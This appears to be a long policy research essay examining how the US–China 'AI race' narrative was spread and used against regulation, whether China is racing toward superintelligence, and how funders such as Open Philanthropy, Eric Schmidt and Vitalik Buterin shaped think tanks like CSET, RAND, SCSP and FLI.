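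The framing has served as an argument for haste. At a congressional hearing on "winning the AI race", one speaker said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this and examines what companies told the White House when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition whose outcome would depend on policy. Even "Superintelligence Strategy", which Schmidt co-wrote, warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

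People also use China to argue against regulation in two incompatible ways. Schmidt once said that China wasn't letting regulation stop anything, so America shouldn't either. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia AI, told a congressional hearing that China's state-driven rules did serious harm, so America shouldn't copy them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024, classes Gupta's remark under "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests.

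Military users are a further problem. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defense, and an agency that buys AI to compete with China may refuse the seller's limits on its use. Jang (2026), in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that Anthropic insisted on keeping its model Claude out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The American government responded by telling the relevant agencies to phase out the company's products. Few companies have argued harder than Anthropic for staying ahead of China, but this did not persuade the government to accept its restrictions.

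Companies would surely have fought regulation without the competition framing and found another argument, as defenders of the framing can point out. But few other arguments let a company present its own freedom from rules as a contribution to national defense.

### Who spread the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, worked with Shakeel Hashim, Yi-Ling Liu and Coleman Snell to trace where the idea of a race with China came from and how technology companies used it to promote export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Their unpublished paper, "When the Chips Are Down", is dated April 2026. Their evidence, as Liu summarized it for Transformer, is mostly public: newspaper advertisements, industry papers, executives' essays and testimony to Congress. For the Biden years, the summary also relies on reporting by Wired and Axios about who worked on the chip controls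 and what officials said in private.

Alexandr Wang is their clearest example. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang, who then ran Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". He had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

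Wang's figure is hard to reconcile with data on private investment. American companies attracted $67.2 billion in private AI investment in 2023 and Chinese companies $7.8 billion, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). Wang may have meant government or military spending, which is harder to measure.

This kind of evidence shows who told the story, when, and what they stood to gain. It can't show that they disbelieved it, and the researchers acknowledge that some had legitimate concerns. It also can't show what officials would have done if the companies had kept quiet. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and assigns more responsibility to state actors and policy commentators, who regard AI as vital to security because it has both civilian and military uses. The two explanations overlap in people like Schmidt,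 who was an executive and then led a government commission.

The research connects safety funders to the competition framing mainly through Open Philanthropy's grantees, such as CSET and RAND, and through ideas. Amodei credited his "entente" strategy to a RAND draft. The belief that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly was common among people worried about safety before it became popular in the White House, and it made China's progress seem much more urgent. None of this shows that a funder asked for a race or paid anyone to promote one. Hashim edits Transformer, and Liu held a residency at the Tarbell Center, a journalism organization. Both organizations receive money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so Hashim and Liu had some reason to go easy on their funder, but they still named it in their research.

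### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued elsewhere that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree, writing that China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and that neither side has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

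Official policy fits this view fairly well. China's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, but a country can lead in factory robots, medical software and cheap chatbots without trying to build a superintelligent system. Premier Li Qiang's 2025 proposals were about access to AI and international cooperation. However, governments don't always announce their most important projects, so public documents are weak evidence about a secret one.

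The evidence on spending is more mixed. Bank of China announced a plan to invest 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI. Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee in December 2025 that China was investing heavily in energy, talent and chips and meaningfully lagged only in chips (Chhabra (2025)). According to a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money "has never been the problem" for his company, but that bans on advanced chips were. China's low private investment may therefore partly reflect limits on what its companies could buy rather than a lack of demand.

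The shortage of chips also limits what China could do if it did want to race. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Those figures leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Even so, a country that dependent on foreign hardware would struggle to hide a huge training project. Anthropic uses the figures to argue that export controls work and should be tighter, but they are also a reason to doubt that China is about to win.

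Some signs point the other way. Reuters reported that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States for security reasons, a precaution one would expect if Beijing considered their knowledge strategically important. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the superpowers are already in a race that is barely under control (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

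Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a race. China is competing hard to build and sell AI, and some of its companies would probably build AGI if they could. But there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is directing a rapid push to build superintelligence. An American policy designed to beat such a push is therefore a response to one that may not exist yet, and it could give the Chinese government a reason to start one.

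### How Beijing reads American safety proposals

Amodei's September essay is a good test because he called for both restraint and an advantage over China. He wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, stop smuggling, and block remote access to data centers abroad.

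Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan noted that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily, another state outlet, said Amodei was motivated by profit.

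Some critics were more careful. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. That does give the company a commercial interest in the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is unwise.

China's security establishment is worried about AI too. In the same week, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that hostile forces could use AI to threaten political and ideological security as well as critical infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An American safety researcher wouldn't count the political dangers as safety problems. Chen accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold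 back other countries' innovation. He also wanted China to move faster in building a system for managing AI's security risks, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the advisory firm Trivium, reconciles these reactions. On the Trivium China Podcast, she argued that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. Limits on open models would also look like a trade measure, partly because about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese one, according to her firm's figures. A major security incident might change Beijing's mind about releasing models openly. But based on China's behavior over COVID-19, Schaefer expects that it would close itself off before it shared what had happened. If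 she is right, a shared scare is less likely to produce cooperation than some people hope.

The competition framing may not have turned Beijing against safety. China's government objects to chip controls whatever reason Washington gives. In May 2025, when Washington's stated reason was not safety, China's commerce ministry told the United States that "tripping others won't make you run faster", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). Chinese officials welcomed the red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing in 2024, which didn't mention chips, but they also required very little of China. Within two weeks of the angry statements about Amodei, China had agreed to continue official talks on AI.

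The suspicion could still obstruct agreements that depend on hardware. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia to explain a suspected capability in its chips, and the company denied that the capability existed. UTS (2025), an Australian university, expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency whether or not the suspicion was true. Chinese officials might well see the hardware-enabled guarantees that Tallinn's fund has supported as a way for the US to spy on data centers, particularly if American supporters also promote them as a way to enforce export controls.

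### Do voters change their minds when they hear about China?

The most direct recent evidence is David Shor's finding that large majorities of both parties still wanted government action after being reminded about China. His update, relayed by thezvi, also reported that 80% of voters thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause widespread job loss in the next five to ten years, and that 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

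Shor's statement doesn't give a percentage for the question about China or say exactly what he told people. It also can't show how many of them changed their minds. To measure that, a pollster has to ask one randomly chosen group about regulation alone and another group the same question after a warning about China. Suppose 80% of the first group and 65% of the second want regulation. Both are large majorities, but the warning would have lowered support by 15 points, which could decide a vote in a divided Congress.

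The timing probably also inflated the results. Shor found that just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as it had in the whole previous year. In another national poll from about that time, nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI development, but that figure doesn't show how they would weigh a Chinese lead.

The race argument doesn't seem to turn most voters against government action. This may be partly because workers who expect AI to replace them have little reason to care which country built it. The argument probably has more effect on officials and members of Congress, who hear it often and could take the blame if China pulled ahead.

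### One policy tested: the limit on renting chips

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on renting American chips abroad is a useful test because it rests on a security argument and its possible effect is fairly easy to estimate. The Institute for Progress attributed a quarter of China's AI computing capacity to remote access. Suppose the rule removed all of that capacity and Chinese companies replaced none of it. They would be set back about five months if their capacity would otherwise double each year, or about three months if it would otherwise triple.

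Five months is close to the length of the pause that FLI requested in 2023. A completely successful rule could therefore let American developers pause once, for most of that length, without losing ground to China. But the rule won't be completely successful, because it permits rentals below a limit. If half the rented capacity remains available, the delay at a doubling rate falls to a little over two months.

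The rule may also reduce one danger directly, because fewer chips should delay the most capable systems from Chinese developers, whose safeguards have sometimes proved weaker than American ones. The rule doesn't affect the models they have already released, which are capable enough to be misused in some ways.

Its effect on haste is harder to judge. Phenomenal World (2025) argued that earlier chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. DeepSeek's complaint about chips suggests that the restrictions hurt the company, though they could also have spurred it to innovate. Beijing was already trying to become self-sufficient, so one more rule probably didn't change its plans much. Over several years, however, such restrictions could add to the stock of Chinese-made chips that no foreign inspector has counted.

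The rule limits who may rent chips. It doesn't require American companies to hurry or stop them from hurrying, so they can use the extra months however they like. Most likely, the rule will modestly and temporarily reduce the danger from Chinese systems, while American development continues at its previous speed.

Supporters of the rule can reply that a few months could be extremely valuable if they come just as AI systems begin to automate AI research, and that chip controls work without any trust in Beijing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) gives critics their best general answer: going fast isn't clearly good even for a country that cares only about itself. If this is right, the months are valuable only if someone uses them to slow down. Two months before his administration issued the rule, President Trump called the effort to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy".

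## How far the funders' views explain the organizations

Open Philanthropy provided most of CSET's funding, and people from CSET later helped design the 2022 chip controls. This doesn't show that those people got their opinions about China from Open Philanthropy. A donor's opinions can influence an organization in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

### Four ways in

A donor can choose the founder. Signs of this would be a grant that depends on one person, early research that resembles that person's previous work, and a donor who keeps funding that person in their next job.

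A donor can also look for groups that already agree with it. The best way to check whether a group held its views before it was funded is to read what it published before its first grant. Even if a grant changes nobody's views, it can change a debate by making the group larger. Suppose ten think tanks employ ten analysts each, and only the analysts at five of them favor chip controls. A donor who doubles the staff of those five with analysts who agree raises the share in favor from 50% to 67%.

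Funders have more direct control through the terms of their grants. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received $250,000 for a report on drone exports. Its chief executive, Michèle Flournoy, who later joined SCSP's board, wrote to the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates about the proposal and asked "whether this is what you had in mind", according to Responsible Statecraft. Such an email is good evidence that a donor helped shape a project, but it doesn't prove that the researchers disbelieved what they wrote.

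Staff can also guess what the donor will want to renew without having to write it down. An investigator could ask former employees, or look for subjects that a group drops as a renewal approaches and takes up again once its money is secure.

### Research on donors and their grantees

The best statistical evidence is about companies. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched public comments on regulations proposed by US agencies from 2003 to 2016, using comments from 892 large companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received corporate foundation money. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same regulation as a company if the company's foundation had given it money the year before. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.

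Bertrand and colleagues compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years, so a lasting similarity between the two can't explain the result. But a company might give just when a nonprofit happens to agree with it about a new regulation. The researchers concede this, but question how often companies could target their gifts so precisely. The study therefore only comes close to separating influence from selection. In an earlier paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), the same economists estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, so most of it probably isn't.

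AI safety donors are harder to study this way. Open Philanthropy had no product to protect from regulation, and it made only three grants to CSET, too few to compare years with and without a grant.

*No such thing as a free donation?* is closer in subject because it deals with foreign policy think tanks and nuclear weapons. All 45 leading think tanks in its sample took money from companies that make nuclear weapons systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. With no unfunded group for comparison, the survey can't show what the money changed. The interviews with nine current or former analysts and four grant managers are more useful. Direct censorship was rare, but nearly all the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said the ministry's main deterrent was "the ability to deny opportunities for funding in the future". One analyst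 was somewhat reassured because the main funder couldn't easily withdraw its money.

The article concludes that donors have the most influence through deciding who gets paid to write at all. It draws on interviews with thirteen people, some of them suggested by other interviewees, so it can show that this kind of influence occurs but not how often.

A rarer kind of study follows one organization as its donor changes. *Donor Power and the News* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2017) is a year-long study of IRIN, a humanitarian news service, as it moved from United Nations funding to a foundation run by a Malaysian billionaire. IRIN's output, target audience and public service values all changed. The donor couldn't have caused these changes just by choosing a group that already agreed with him. But this is a single case from journalism, and leaving the UN might have changed IRIN whatever the new donor's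 views.

### The cases compared

The table treats the main organizations in the same way. The share of the money is the named donor's share.

| Organization (donor) | Donor's stated aim | Terms | Share of the money | Leaders' background | Output on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET (Open Philanthropy) | Good advice; less fixation on superiority | Five years, then general support | Most | Intelligence research, defense | Chip controls, data on Chinese technology, some work on accidents |
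| RAND (Open Philanthropy) | Inform policymakers about new technology | Mostly at the president's discretion | Under 5% of revenue | Intelligence research, White House | Securing model weights; a case for limited cooperation |
| SCSP (Schmidt) | Organize the country to compete | Donor founded and chairs it | Apparently all at first | Google; the commission on AI | National mobilization, limits on China's chip industry |
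| FLI (Buterin) | Lower several catastrophic risks, promote peace | No conditions | Probably most of the endowment | Academic science | Opposition to a race; little research on China |
| Safe AI Forum (Open Philanthropy) | AI policy work | Two grants | About half of known grants | Leading AI scientists convened its dialogues | Red lines agreed with Chinese scientists |

The evidence that a funder influenced an organization through its founder is strongest for CSET. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET depended heavily on its founder, Matheny, whom Open Philanthropy later funded at RAND. Open Philanthropy believed he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. CSET staff also reviewed the grant page before publication, so they knew their donor thought officials were too attached to superiority, but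 their most influential work still helped officials pursue superiority.

The way Open Philanthropy checked Matheny's reputation may explain part of this. It spoke to leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they found him well informed and credible. It therefore chose him partly because the people whose thinking it hoped to change already trusted him. That trust would make officials more likely to read his reports, but they tend to trust people who share most of their assumptions.

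Fear of losing Open Philanthropy's funding poorly explains CSET's work on chips. Matheny publicly called for controls on chipmaking equipment less than two years into the first grant, which ran for five years. Staff who wanted to please Open Philanthropy had more reason to write about accidents and restraint. The Hewlett Foundation, a second donor, had a similar interest, since it listed both international cooperation and geopolitical competition among the subjects of its 2024 grant.

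At RAND, Open Philanthropy again chose a person, Matheny, and let him decide most of the spending, but some of the results came closer to its original aim. The Pentagon was already paying RAND for research on fighting China, which may have left Matheny freer to use donor money for other questions.

Schmidt's opinions explain SCSP better than any other donor's opinions explain a grantee, though government service had already shaped both him and most of its staff. But SCSP's strategy includes a national push toward the most advanced AI, and Schmidt has been warier of such a push. He may have changed his mind, or he may let his staff go further than he would.

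Buterin gave his money to an existing group, FLI, and immediately gave up control of it. FLI's leaders now decide both what to say and whether to pay for it, as Schmidt does at SCSP. FLI and SCSP have the most definite positions on China in the table, and they take opposite sides. People who need nobody's approval may speak more plainly, though two cases can't establish that.

MIRI began campaigning for a ban after receiving general support from Open Philanthropy, so such support evidently doesn't prevent a grantee from changing its position. MIRI's opinion of the race was already well known when Tallinn's fund backed it in 2025, which suggests that the fund chose MIRI for its views rather than influencing them.

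### The audience

An organization that wants to persuade someone has to say things that person will listen to. Comparing CSET with the Safe AI Forum comes fairly close to testing whether the audience or the funder's views explain what an organization says, because Open Philanthropy funded both and their audiences differed. CSET's researchers told Congress how to restrict Chinese chipmaking, while the forum's scientists signed a statement that they could present to Chinese officials. Open Philanthropy's opinion of China can't explain that difference, though it helps explain why CSET got so much more money.

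Comparing two organizations with the same audience gives a similar answer. CSET and SCSP both wrote for Washington, and both came to support chip controls and a stronger American technology industry, even though their donors disagreed about superiority. They differed more on risk, which CSET gave more attention, and their donors' opinions are a plausible reason for that difference.

In their draft paper *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) studied pressure from the Washington audience directly. In 2023 they surveyed 495 foreign policy and security professionals, mostly at think tanks, and then interviewed 55. They asked a randomly chosen half of the survey group to give their names before answering. If people hide moderate opinions about China, those who gave their names should sound more hawkish than the rest.

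Across the whole sample, giving a name made little difference to people's answers. But about 22% said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure over China policy. Within that group, those who gave their names were more hawkish on several questions, by a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. This result is exploratory and comes from a small subgroup, and only 6.3% of the people invited completed the survey. Some people with milder views also dropped out when asked for their names, which would tend to hide an effect.

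The interviews suggest that people change their language more often than their advice. Cerny and Truex use the term "discourse mirroring" for presenting a proposal in the language of threat to make it more persuasive. FLI's 2025 advice to the White House is an example. A reader who judges a group by its vocabulary may therefore overestimate how hawkish it is, though CSET did support a hawkish policy, chip controls.

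### The labor market

Donors have to hire from the people available, and many people who know how Washington works learned it in the security agencies. In *What Do Think Tanks Think?*, Hanania and Abrahms (2022) found that think tank staff were 0.47 standard deviations more hawkish than professors of international relations on a general measure of support for military intervention. If opinions in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average think tank employee is more hawkish than about 68% of the professors. Accounting for political ideology reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

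Staff at think tanks nearer to Capitol Hill were even more hawkish, as were professors who had worked for the federal government. Hanania and Abrahms think the main reason is that people who favor intervention seek jobs with influence. But they surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that the jobs changed people's views, and their measure of hawkishness didn't cover AI or chips.

The hiring pool isn't uniformly hawkish about China, though. In Cerny and Truex's survey, after weighting for party, about 34% of respondents agreed that American security would be in jeopardy without rapid action to contain China, and 43% disagreed. About 78% wanted the two governments to cooperate on shared concerns. A donor who wanted a think tank less focused on competition with China could have found people to staff it, but might have had more trouble finding people with Matheny's contacts.

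Tarun Chhabra's career is the closest thing to a test of whether a person's views change with who pays them. His position on keeping an American advantage hardly changed between his jobs at CSET, in the White House and at Anthropic. He may well have chosen employers who agreed with him, but that would also make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy gave him the idea.

### Events in US–China relations

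China's plans, the trade war and the military exercises around Taiwan probably explain why so many groups wrote about China, whoever funded them. But these events can't explain the groups' conclusions, because SCSP and FLI responded to the same events with opposite recommendations.

CSET and the Institute for Progress kept working on competition with China in 2026, although US–China relations had calmed. In the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group described a "tactical truce" after the previous year's tariffs and export restrictions. Drezner (2026) wrote that Trump had said noticeably little against China since launching a war with Iran. If think tanks simply followed events or the president, they should have softened too. This is only a rough test, because grants and staff contracts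 last for years and a truce of a few months may be too short to show an effect.

CSET could eventually be a better test. If other donors have replaced Open Philanthropy's large grants, someone who knew the dates and sizes of the new gifts could compare CSET's work before and after the change, as Scott and colleagues did with IRIN. Many think tanks disclose even less about their donors than CSET does. On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* reports that 18 of the top 50 in the United States publish nothing about their funders.
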